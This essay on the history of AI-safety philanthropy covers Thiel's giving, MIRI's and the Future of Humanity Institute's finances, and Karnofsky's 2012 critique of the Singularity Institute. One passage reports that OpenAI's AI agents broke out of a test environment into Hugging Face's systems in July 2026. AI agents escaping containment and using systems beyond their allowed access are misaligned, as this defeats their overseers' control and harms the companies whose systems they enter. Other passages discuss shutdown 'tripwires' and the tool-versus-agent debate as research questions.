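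Thiel promised more than twice as much for research on ageing. In September 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research* (2006) described the foundation as the creation of Aubrey de Grey, a scientist who claimed to be close to letting people live for thousands of years. This cause only partly fits Thiel's rule. The work was long-term, since Thiel said it might help people 100 or 200 years later, and de Grey's theories were too controversial for most universities. But a treatment that slowed ageing would find plenty of buyers, and it is the long wait that deters investors, because a patent lasts 20 years and might expire before anyone had a product to sell.

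The Seasteading Institute, which Thiel co-founded in 2008, aimed to create floating communities beyond the reach of existing governments. In an interview with McCullagh (2011), *Talking tech with Peter Thiel, investor and philanthropist*, Thiel said that people who found a company can set its basic rules, while people who join a large old one can change things only at the margins. He asked why nobody could start a new country in the same way. The project was unconventional, but it is much less clear whether it would benefit everyone, since the first people to gain would be those who moved there, and they could be charged rent. By 2014 Thiel was talking about it almost in the past tense, and he told Parloff that it was "quite hard to do, both technologically and culturally".

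Thiel's most famous program, the Thiel Fellowship, hardly fits the rule, because Silicon Valley already had investors looking for young founders to back. Announced in 2010, it paid people under 20 to skip college and start companies. The first 24 fellows received $100,000 each, a total of $2.4 million, which is more than he has given to the Singularity Institute.

Thiel gave Parloff a different reason for such gifts: he looked for issues where the money would do some good and also draw attention to something larger. The fellowship drew attention to his belief that colleges were overcharging students for credentials. Breakout Labs, which funded start-ups too speculative for investors or government grants, drew attention to his belief that technology outside computing had stagnated. One of these start-ups used $350,000 from the foundation to grow leather from animal cells, and later attracted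 venture capital. Thiel was giving partly to persuade people of his views, and a small gift to an unusual cause may do that better than a large gift to a hospital.

### The evening at the Palace of Fine Arts

On 7 December 2010, Thiel's foundation held an event in San Francisco called "Breakthrough Philanthropy" for Silicon Valley's wealthy. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* estimated the audience at 200, while the Santa Fe Institute, which presented there, estimated about 300. Eight nonprofits each had about five minutes to pitch their work, much as founders do to venture capitalists.

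| Organisation | Speaker | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Seasteading Institute | Patri Friedman | Self-governing communities at sea |
| Singularity Institute | Michael Vassar | Safe smarter-than-human AI |
| Singularity University | Neil Jacobstein | Teaching people about fast-moving technologies |
| SENS Foundation | Mike Kope | Treatments to reverse ageing |
| Humanity+ | Ben Goertzel | Improving human beings through technology |
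| Foresight Institute | Christine Peterson | Nanotechnology |
| Santa Fe Institute | Chris Wood | Research on complex systems |
| X Prize Foundation | Peter Diamandis | Prizes for breakthroughs, such as cheaper genome sequencing |

Thiel's foundation promised to match each guest's donations until New Year's Day, up to $1,000 for each of the eight organisations, or $8,000 per guest. With 200 guests, the offer was worth up to $1.6 million, or $200,000 for each organisation.

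In his closing remarks, Thiel distinguished "extensive" technologies, which copy something that already works, from "intensive" ones, which make the best things in the world dramatically better. He admitted that the eight groups might sound "really weird and really strange", but he thought anything nobody had done before would sound that way. He later built his book *Zero to One* on the same distinction, using the example of building 100 typewriters versus turning a typewriter into a word processor.

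Thiel thought conventional philanthropy was mostly extensive. China Daily contrasted him with the Gates Foundation, which had spent billions on basic health care for some of the world's poorest people, whereas Thiel wanted scientific advances that would eventually spread to everybody. This contrast is too simple, because the Gates Foundation also pays scientists to develop new vaccines. And under the method in the previous section, malaria nets are no less valuable because they already exist. Donors can use Thiel's distinction to find work that others miss, but not to show that the work is better.

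The head of Benetech, a technology charity, attended and described the evening in Benetech's *Breakthrough Philanthropy*. He arrived sceptical, but most of the pitches won him over. The Singularity Institute's was the only one that "didn't work at all" for him. He was more impressed by Thiel's willingness to accept that most of his grants would fail. He reasoned that if one group in eight changed society, it would justify the other seven, though it might take ten to thirty years to find out.

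Venture capitalists reason the same way, but they eventually find out which companies succeeded and can invest the profits in new ones. A donor to the Singularity Institute had no such feedback, so they could easily keep funding a failure or abandon a success.

The event doesn't seem to have brought in much money for AI safety. Observers linked one large gift to it, $500,000 from Jason Hope, an Arizona businessman, to the SENS Foundation for its work on ageing. Fight Aging!'s *$500,000 for the SENS Foundation from the Breakthrough Philanthropy Meeting* suggested that the gift more likely came from long networking behind the scenes, and Thiel's match would have added only $1,000 to it. Fight Aging! quoted another visitor who found that many guests already had ties to at least one of the groups, so the speakers were partly addressing people who agreed with them. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder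 of Facebook, also attended and later became AI safety's largest funder, but he came to the cause another way.

Some critics thought Thiel's whole approach expressed Silicon Valley's prejudices. Jacob Weisberg, the editor of Slate, called Thiel's philosophy "puerile libertarianism, infused with futurist fantasy". He was angriest about the fellowship, which he thought would teach young people to get rich instead of helping others or pursuing knowledge for its own sake. Larry Summers, a former president of Harvard, later called the fellowship the most misdirected philanthropy of the decade. Neither criticism bears on whether advanced AI might be dangerous, but Weisberg's raises a question about Thiel's judgment, since a donor with no method for deciding what is worthwhile may fund what suits his politics.

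Charles Rubin, a political scientist at Duquesne University, had written critically about some of these movements. He told China Daily that they all assumed scientific knowledge and technical power would keep growing at an accelerating rate, which is also what Silicon Valley believes about itself. If he was right, the charitable cause presented to the audience reflected what its members already believed.

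Rubin's description suits the Singularity Institute better than Thiel. From about 2008 Thiel argued in talks and essays that progress had slowed badly in energy, transport, medicine and space travel, and that advances in computing had hidden this. He feared that a world without growth would drift into conflict and perhaps extinction. He and Yudkowsky both thought humanity might destroy itself, but Thiel saw slow technological progress as a major danger.

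### Investing instead of giving

Thiel could also act on his beliefs about AI by investing in it. Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* describes a talk at the 2007 Summit in which he said that a Singularity would presumably leave one company or team worth more than everything else put together, so an investor who believed in it should buy a share in whoever might bring it about. He saw no point in betting on catastrophe, because correctly predicting the end of the world wouldn't make an investor much money.

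This is sound advice for an investor, and it shows why investing can't replace giving. Suppose an AI company has a 10% chance of producing a marvellous future and a 10% chance of killing everyone. The investor profits in the first case and can't collect or pay anything in the second, so halving the second risk adds little to the portfolio's value, though it matters a great deal to everyone else. The market rewarded building AI much more strongly than making it safe, so by Thiel's own rule safety was the part that needed charity.

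Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were founding the AI company DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman, went to the Singularity Summit in August 2010 partly to meet Thiel. According to the journalist Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021), they met him at a party at his house, where Hassabis caught his attention by talking about chess instead of asking for money. Metz has also reported that Yudkowsky introduced them. Thiel's venture firm then invested a little over $2 million in DeepMind, more than he ever gave the institute. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a price that press reports put between $400 million and $650 million.

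The Singularity Institute's conference thus helped launch one of the most important AI companies. Legg was worried about the dangers of AI, so the institute's supporters could hope that a careful company would develop advanced AI first. But the conference also shows how a charity devoted to safety can speed up the technology it considers dangerous, by gathering people who believe in that technology and introducing them to investors.

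### The turn away

Thiel's last gift to MIRI with a known date was the December 2013 match. In April 2026 MIRI listed his foundation among its past contributors, meaning donors who had given it less than $500 in the previous five years. Thiel did not announce a break with MIRI at the time.

In talks from 2023 onwards, Thiel explained why he had stopped funding the Singularity Institute. He said that by about 2015 its people no longer seemed to be working very hard on building AI and had become gloomy about where it would lead. They had gone, he said, from transhumanists, who want to improve humanity through technology, to Luddites. This is a roughly correct description of the institute's direction. After 2013 it concentrated on the mathematics of keeping AI under control, and in 2023 Yudkowsky was publicly calling for a halt to advanced AI development, as Timelines Wiki records. Yudkowsky's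 position was by then close to Bill Joy's, which Thiel had rejected in 2007 while he was still giving the institute money.

Thiel has also attacked Yudkowsky's influence on others. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that over dinner in November 2023 he had warned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Yudkowsky had "programmed" half the company's staff to believe in such dangers. Nation's *The 'Antichrist' Theory* reports that Thiel warned of a one-world government in a series of private lectures about the Antichrist in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025. In recordings obtained by the *Washington Post*, he said that this century's Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, and named the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples of the type. The religious language was new, but he had told *Reason* 18 years earlier that a ban on dangerous technology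 would require a totalitarian world state.

Thiel has come to expect less from AI. He told the *New York Times* in June 2025 that he expected it to matter about as much as the internet had in the late 1990s. A donor who believes this has little reason to fund work on preventing an AI takeover, even if he still thinks one is possible.

The foundation's recent grants look different from its 2010 program. Kindora, a commercial database, lists $426,775 given in 2025 to DonorsTrust, which runs donor-advised funds. Outsiders can't easily tell where that money went next. Kindora also lists several grants through Imitatio, a program devoted to the ideas of the French thinker René Girard, whom Thiel came to admire as a student.

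Thiel now also campaigns against the Giving Pledge, the promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth. He told the *New York Times* that he had strongly discouraged people from signing it and "gently encouraged them to unsign it". *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him calling it an "Epstein-adjacent, fake Boomer club". He has approached about a dozen signatories, according to *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows* (Shibu, 2026). He says most of those he has talked to regret joining, but this is only his account of private conversations. The Pledge gained only four new signatories in 2024 but 14 in 2025, so it is hard to see his influence in the figures. Buffett calls the Pledge "quite a success".

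One of the people Thiel approached was Elon Musk, who had signed the Giving Pledge in 2012. Thiel said in the lectures that he had warned Musk that his money would go to left-wing nonprofits chosen by Bill Gates, according to *Peter Thiel says he warned Elon Musk to ditch donating* (Coacci, 2025). He said that, given Musk's chance of dying in the coming year, keeping the pledge amounted to giving Gates an expected $1.4 billion. Musk's fortune was then about $473 billion, so if he left half of it to charity, Thiel's figure implies about a 0.6% chance of death within the year.

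The multiplication is reasonable, but the premise is wrong. The Pledge isn't legally binding, and signatories choose their own causes, so Gates has no say over their money. Jed McCaleb, for example, signed in 2025 and has given MIRI $773,137.

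## Raising money without near-term results: two research institutes

Thiel's $1.6 million is a small part of what the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, has raised. Donors gave it about $61.6 million between 2010 and 2024 alone, according to the tax returns in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. For most of those years it had a counterpart at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. Both institutes worried about advanced AI and had to find donors for research that might take decades to prove useful, if it ever did. In the winter of 2025–26 MIRI raised $16.3 million, about two years of its planned spending. Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, and FHI never spent a large part of its biggest grant.

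### Conferences, matching drives and fan fiction

The Singularity Institute started with money from its co-founders Brian and Sabine Atkins and began taking public donations in April 2001, once it had tax-exempt status. It had little to show its first donors. According to Timelines Wiki, it started work on Flare, a programming language for building AI, in July 2001 and cancelled the project in 2003.

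With no interim results to report, the institute had to give people another reason to donate now, and a matching drive's deadline provided one. After Thiel's first drive the institute ran others, including one in the winter of 2010–11 in which Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans matched gifts up to $125,000. The deadlines seem to matter. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that in MIRI's latest drive, which closed on 31 December 2025, 71% of the money from individuals arrived on or after Christmas Day and nearly a third on the last day. The end of the American tax year probably explains some of that rush.

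The institute also earned money from the Singularity Summit, a conference that people could enjoy right away. It held the first one at Stanford in 2006 and ran the conference through 2012. In 2011 it earned $282,134 from its services, 30% of its income. Most of this must have come from the Summit, because the figure fell to $1,203 in 2013, after the institute had sold the conference to Singularity University. It also reported about $700,000 from selling assets in 2012 and 2013, which may include the price of the Summit. Some supporters welcomed the sale because it freed the staff for research. But MIRI had given up its most visible product and a source of income that didn't depend on what people thought of its mathematical research.

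Fiction brought in donors too. From 2010 to 2015 Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction whose hero reasons like a scientist. At least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013 had first come across the institute through it. Readers could form an opinion of Yudkowsky's mind from the story even if, like most people, they couldn't judge a proof about self-modifying software.

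In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803 from the institute, a serious loss for an organization as small as it was then. A year later its net assets were only about $440,000, even though it recovered some of the stolen money through the courts.

### Reviewing the mathematics

After selling the Summit, MIRI concentrated on what it called "agent foundations", the mathematics of how an ideal reasoning machine should think and act. Very few people could tell donors whether this work was any good. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, provided the best record of this problem when it considered a large grant to MIRI in 2016 and published an account of its review.

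MIRI submitted five of its best recent results. Four dealt with *logical uncertainty*, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, some digit of π lies so far along that nobody will ever calculate it. Its value is fixed, but a sensible reasoner would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10%. MIRI wanted general rules for such cases. The other result concerned how a program could reason reliably about programs similar to itself.

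Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Two of them read each of the four papers, and eight outside academics also took part. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and its relevance, and the group then discussed it for a whole day.

The reviewers and advisers did not reach a clear verdict. Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone qualified to assess the paper on self-reasoning and settled for one outside reviewer, who thought few computer scientists could have done the work. Another paper got very mixed reviews. Overall, reviewers found the results technically serious but unimpressive, and the advisers compared the total output to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers disagreed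 about the work's importance, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. But they broadly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers wouldn't be impressed. It told Open Philanthropy beforehand that they would need far more discussion than they had time for, and that this would be true whether or not the research had made substantial progress. Suppose a donor accepts this and starts with a 20% belief that the research is valuable. The donor expects a reviewer to be unimpressed 90% of the time if it is valuable and 95% of the time if it isn't. After a poor review, the probability that the research is valuable becomes

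(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.19

The poor review lowers the donor's belief that the research is valuable by only one percentage point. A good review would have raised it to 33%, because valuable research gets good reviews twice as often as other research. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a donor could reasonably keep giving after a disappointing review. The donor might also keep funding bad research, because MIRI's prediction could be used to dismiss criticism whether the research was good or bad.

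Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It wasn't sure of its own assessment, and it wanted to support an unusual approach in a field with few full-time researchers. It also credited MIRI with describing the dangers of AI in detail before almost anyone else. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far.

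The following year, a machine-learning researcher reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction, its method for handling logical uncertainty, and strongly praised it. The researcher was interested in AI safety, and others in the field considered them outstanding. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) gives this review as a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of its advisers' opinions on balance. By then it had also made several other grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

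### Research that donors could not read

Logical induction was one of the five results in the 2016 review. MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so no outside academic assessed it. MIRI published the work later that year, and Open Philanthropy then raised its support from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year, partly because of one expert's opinion of the work.

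In 2018 MIRI decided to keep much of its new research private by default, in case others used a discovery about AI to cause harm. This meant potential donors could no longer send that research to an expert to judge its quality.

The policy doesn't seem to have driven away donors who already knew MIRI. Contributions fell from $5.5 million in 2018 to $4.5 million in 2019, then rose to $7.6 million in 2020. Open Philanthropy gave $2,652,500 in February 2019 (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019) and $7,703,750 in 2020. A committee set the size of the 2020 grant by combining its members' judgments, and Open Philanthropy said it saw the pros and cons much as it had before. This grant, MIRI's largest, therefore didn't depend on any new public argument for its research, and someone unfamiliar with MIRI would have had to trust the committee.

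This left MIRI heavily dependent on one funder. The 2020 grant, together with money still due from the previous one, came to $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of MIRI's expected budget for 2020 and 2021, according to MIRI (2020). About $1.46 million of the new grant was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had agreed to support Open Philanthropy's work on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy then dropped the partnership, but MIRI said in an update to its *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that other funders had supplied Delo's share. Working through Open Philanthropy protected MIRI from the loss of one donor, but MIRI had no such protection if Open Philanthropy itself lost interest.

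Open Philanthropy gave MIRI four grants totaling $14.6 million from 2016 to 2020. MIRI received no grant as large as the last one in the next few years. From 2022 to 2024, it raised only $3.4 million in contributions from all sources.

### One very good year

MIRI could manage without another such grant because people who had made money in cryptocurrency had given it so much. Their gifts became important in 2017 and peaked in 2021. This table shows figures from the tax returns for selected years, in millions of dollars.

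| Year | Contributions | Total income | Spending | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 2013 | 1.33 | 1.72 | 0.70 | 1.78 |
| 2016 | 2.28 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 3.10 |
| 2017 | 5.85 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 |
| 2020 | 7.63 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 |
| 2021 | 25.77 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 |
| 2022 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 |
| 2024 | 0.60 | 1.53 | 6.51 | 15.24 |

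MIRI received 42% of its 2010–2024 contributions in 2021 alone. In 2024 it earned slightly more from investments than it received in gifts, which covered only 9% of its spending.

Such uneven income makes it hard to plan research. Progress on a difficult problem may take several years, and an institute that hires people after a good year may have to dismiss them if donations fall. To cope, MIRI tries to keep two years of spending in reserve, and at the end of 2021 it had more than four. It had run yearly fundraisers for more than a decade, but after 2019 it didn't run another until December 2025.

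MIRI didn't use the windfall to grow. It had scaled back its team, so its spending fell by more than a fifth in 2022, even though it had more money than ever before. For a few years, then, lack of money didn't limit its work.

In 2026 MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* named these as its largest contributors, each of whom had given at least $500,000:

| Donor, in MIRI's order | Description |
|---|---|
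| Anonymous | Ethereum investor, gave in 2018 and 2021 |
| Open Philanthropy | Grantmaker |
| Vitalik Buterin | Co-founder of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network |
| Anonymous | Ethereum investor, gave in 2026 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Developer of Skype and Kazaa |
| Thiel Foundation | Peter Thiel's private foundation |
| Anonymous | Ethereum investor, gave in 2017 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Nonprofit |
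| Jed McCaleb | Developer of the cryptocurrencies Ripple and Stellar |
| Loren Merritt | Developer of video software |
| Edwin Evans | Co-founder of Linc Global and MIRI board member |
| Richard Schwall | Founder of a charity called Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens |

Five of the twelve donors made their names or their money in cryptocurrency, four of them in connection with Ethereum. MIRI's income therefore depends partly on the cryptocurrency market, and MIRI has suggested that a fall in prices may have held back its fundraising drive in late 2025. The list includes no university or government agency. Tallinn now ranks above Thiel's foundation, which was ahead of him in an earlier version of the list.

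### James Martin's gift to Oxford

FHI started with the sort of donor that MIRI spent years looking for. James Martin, a technology writer and computing entrepreneur, thought the 21st century would be "make or break" for humanity. In 2005 he made what was then the largest gift in Oxford's history, more than £70 million, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Bostrom, then a junior researcher in the university's philosophy faculty, had met Martin and presented his own plans to Oxford's fundraising office. FHI's staff liked to tell a story that Bostrom had sat next to Martin at a dinner for donors.

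Martin's gift created a school of several institutes to study the century's problems, and FHI got a small share of the money, at first for only three years. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a final report by Sandberg (2024), who had worked at FHI since 2006, the Martin School provided £1.3 million from 2006 to 2012 and another £1.2 million by 2014. Together, the two sums were less than 4% of Martin's gift but 60% of FHI's funding in its first decade.

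Even with a sympathetic donor, FHI had to produce quick results. It had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom, and they needed other grants. Their first major project, on the ethics of improving human abilities with technology, was for the European Union. They wrote the papers it required and tried to spend the rest of their time on the questions they cared about. By July 2007 they had published 40 journal articles in less than two years, some of which had little to do with humanity's long-term future. Sandberg quotes a complaint that private donors might see these less relevant papers and decide not to give, although FHI was writing them only because private donors hadn't given enough.

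From 2013 to 2016 the reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI £0.9 million to study whether insurers were all relying on the same flawed models of disasters. The research was useful to Amlin, and FHI learned something about risk, but Sandberg admits it wasn't a natural fit.

FHI's finances changed after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the dangers of advanced AI, in 2014. The book began as one chapter of a broader work on existential risk and took about five years. A less patient funder might have asked him to finish the original book on schedule.

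| Funder | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

The 2018 grant was more than three times the total that the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given in FHI's first decade. It was also the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. FHI grew to about 40 people and set up programs for young researchers. Its staff advised members of the British parliament and spoke at the United Nations.

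### The faculty's control

FHI couldn't spend its money freely because the money went through Oxford's philosophy faculty, which had few administrators to handle new appointments. Even a small grant that the funder and the university had both approved took 308 emails to reach FHI's account. FHI's staff adopted 308 emails as a unit of administrative effort, which they called "the Oxford". The university's pay scales also applied to everyone FHI hired, whereas MIRI could pay what it wished. In 2021 MIRI paid one well-known programmer, Edward Kmett, about $600,000.

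In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. It occasionally allowed exceptions, but young researchers left when their contracts ended and FHI couldn't replace them. As a result, much of the £13.3 million went unspent. During the pandemic a donor offered to pay for FHI to expand its COVID-19 forecasts to the whole world. The grant would have been too difficult for the university to administer, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened.

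Sandberg describes these years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He acknowledges that his is an insider's account, and Ough gives more of the faculty's side. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Its staff broke rules about email and travel, and once left the faculty to pay for a guest's phone card. More seriously, FHI had grown larger than the faculty and employed many people who weren't philosophers. The faculty valued articles in leading philosophy journals, which FHI's staff had less reason to write once they had generous donors. Chris Timpson, who became the faculty's chair in 2018, declined to be interviewed, so what is known of the faculty's reasons comes mostly from other people.

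FHI made its position worse in several ways. It asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to give it more independence, and Oxford took this badly. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led FHI's program for young researchers, resigned and wrote Bostrom a letter criticising him for putting his own research ahead of the institute's relations with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and in August it told him it didn't consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

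Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. The university told Bostrom that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part in the decision. Publicly, Oxford said only that it regularly considered "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It recognised the institute's "important contribution" and expected other researchers at the university to continue the work. In a farewell quoted in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty.

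FHI could have left Oxford earlier. Its AI governance team left in 2021 and has prospered as an independent organisation. The rest of FHI also considered leaving, and discussed joining a college or the physics faculty, but its members valued their connection with Oxford. That connection had brought them Martin's money and made their strange ideas seem more respectable. Bostrom later said he wished he had shut FHI down himself in 2019 or 2020.

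The Global Priorities Institute also studied how to improve the long-term future and belonged to the same faculty, but it outlasted FHI, so conflict with the faculty was not inevitable for institutes of this kind. Ough thinks other academics could recognise its work more easily than FHI's. Sandberg concedes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" and concludes that long-term funding with few conditions is more valuable than a very large grant.

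### Distant results or weak work

Open Philanthropy's grants suggest that something other than donors' impatience explains MIRI's lean years. In 2016 Open Philanthropy already considered the risks of advanced AI an outstanding cause, despite the long wait for results. Two years later it gave £13.3 million to FHI for research that was at least as hard to test. Its main objection to MIRI was that the institute's mathematics seemed unlikely to help. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy in 2016, had publicly criticised MIRI in 2012.

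Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had led some mainstream AI researchers to dismiss AI safety, or to avoid it for fear of being associated with MIRI. A donor who agreed might have refused to fund MIRI while giving generously to other AI-safety groups.

Still, it is hard to tell weak research from research that nobody can evaluate yet. In 2016 the reviewers had no transformative AI to test MIRI's theories on, so they had to guess how people would eventually build it. Later events gave the sceptics some support. By about 2022 technical research was no longer MIRI's main work, and it now mostly tries to persuade the public and governments to halt the race to build smarter-than-human AI. This change doesn't prove that the mathematics was bad, because even good mathematics could have come too late to be useful.

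The new work produces results that donors can see. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned, and MIRI (2025) said it didn't know how many past donors would pay for public campaigning. That December, MIRI set out to raise $6 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker associated with Tallinn, offered to match the first $1.6 million.

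About 350 donors gave MIRI $1.8 million, which with the full match made a total of $3.4 million. This was more than any of its previous drives had raised, but only 57% of the target. More than half of the donors were new, but returning donors gave 62% of the money. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $10 million, together seven times what the 350 donors had given in December.

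## Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna: from refusal to largest funder

Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are now the largest funders of AI safety, but they entered the field only after their adviser, Holden Karnofsky, changed his mind about it. Karnofsky was at first a critic of the best-known AI-safety charity. He and Elie Hassenfeld founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. Moskovitz and Tuna wanted GiveWell's kind of help in giving away their Facebook fortune, and Karnofsky advised them for more than a decade.

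A friend introduced Tuna to Karnofsky, and they talked about adding iodine to salt, a cheap way to protect the mental development of iodine-deficient children. She told the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, in "Giving in the Light of Reason," that the conversation made her wonder how many other causes were equally "promising and neglected". She joined GiveWell's board in 2011. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, then worked with GiveWell on a search for causes beyond global health. That search grew into Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

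### The case against the Singularity Institute

In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't think the Singularity Institute was a good use of a donation. It bothered him that the arguments for such charities would sound just as good whatever the facts about the world, the project or its staff.

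Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, challenged Karnofsky in the comments. Beckstead wrote that a single vote in some American states has about a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody thinks voters are being fooled by a tiny probability. A project with the same chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point would cut it by one in a billion on average. Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly do that. Karnofsky answered that he would happily pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but that he couldn't trust any figure for the institute's projects.

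In a conversation with Karnofsky published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, who supported the institute, said he would like to see research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. Tallinn admitted that nobody could judge the value of such tools so long before they were needed, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his concern.

Karnofsky set out his full case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in May 2012. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and conceded that most of the complaints were either correct or had not been answered clearly in writing. He then answered them point by point in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012).

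The institute wanted to work out how to give safe goals to an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which Karnofsky described as a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. He thought this plan was itself dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked a proof that an AGI's goals were safe, he put the chance of disaster from switching it on above 90%. The proof might contain a mistake, or its definition of safety might be wrong, as often happens in cryptography. The AGI might also have a false picture of the world. Nobody could have tested the theory first, and he thought complex plans usually fail without testing. Muehlhauser agreed that the task was extremely hard and listed several more ways to fail at it, but he replied that an unsafe AGI was almost certain if nobody tried.

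Karnofsky thought it would be safer to build tools instead of agents. Google Maps, for example, is a tool that scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Both kinds of program calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then reports that action and the reasoning behind it, whereas an agent carries the action out. Since programmers can leave out that last step, he saw no reason why an AGI had to be an agent. People could even use a tool AGI to study how to make agents safe. He complained that the institute had published almost nothing about this possibility.

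Muehlhauser relied here on a reply by Yudkowsky, who argued that a tool powerful enough to be useful would need the same inner machinery as an agent, including a model of the world that included its user. The same specialists would therefore have to check it for the same hidden dangers. Companies would also want agents, because agents are more useful, and even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this last point, arguing that a programmer reckless enough to release an untested agent wouldn't bother with any theory of safety either, so it would make more sense to work on stopping such people.

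Muehlhauser was right about what companies would want. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident doesn't show that the institute's mathematics would have helped, which was the other point in dispute.

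Karnofsky also thought the institute was preparing for one very specific future. Specialised AI systems, he argued, might transform the world long before anyone built an AGI, which would make a theory written in 2012 useless. He compared the work to designing Facebook before the internet existed, and thought it over 90% likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. Muehlhauser replied that the institute wanted to train people who could judge which research would matter as the technology changed, rather than bet on one design. The case for this assumed only that machines will eventually perform most tasks, that they may not do what people want, and that research begun now can improve the odds of a good outcome. This is easier to defend than the position Karnofsky attacked, but it is a weaker reason to choose this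 institute over any other group of clever people.

His remaining complaints concerned the organisation.

| Karnofsky's complaint | Muehlhauser's reply |
|---|---|
| Few impressive people endorsed its views, and even its supporter Peter Thiel seemed to disagree with them | True, but the institute hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements |
| It avoided tests of its ability, such as producing a commercially useful invention | Inventions would distract it from research that might take 30 years to prove right or wrong |
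| Its staff believed they were unusually rational but had no achievements to show for it | They had often overrated themselves, though rationality only weakly predicts success |
| It spent most of its time on things other than AI theory | A research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year, so it had to find supporters first |
| The theft of 2009 came to more than a fifth of that year's budget | It had tightened its financial controls |

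The complaint about how the institute spent its time had some merit. Karnofsky (2011) published notes of an interview in which the institute's staff said their president was trying to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of diet research.

### Tiny probabilities and large estimates

Supporters often told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its chance of success was minute, because so much was at stake. He rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's mugging and added that the institute's own leaders rejected it too. Muehlhauser confirmed that the institute's position was that the probability of a large effect was *not* tiny. The two men therefore agreed that a tiny chance of success didn't justify a donation, but disagreed about how large the institute's chance was.

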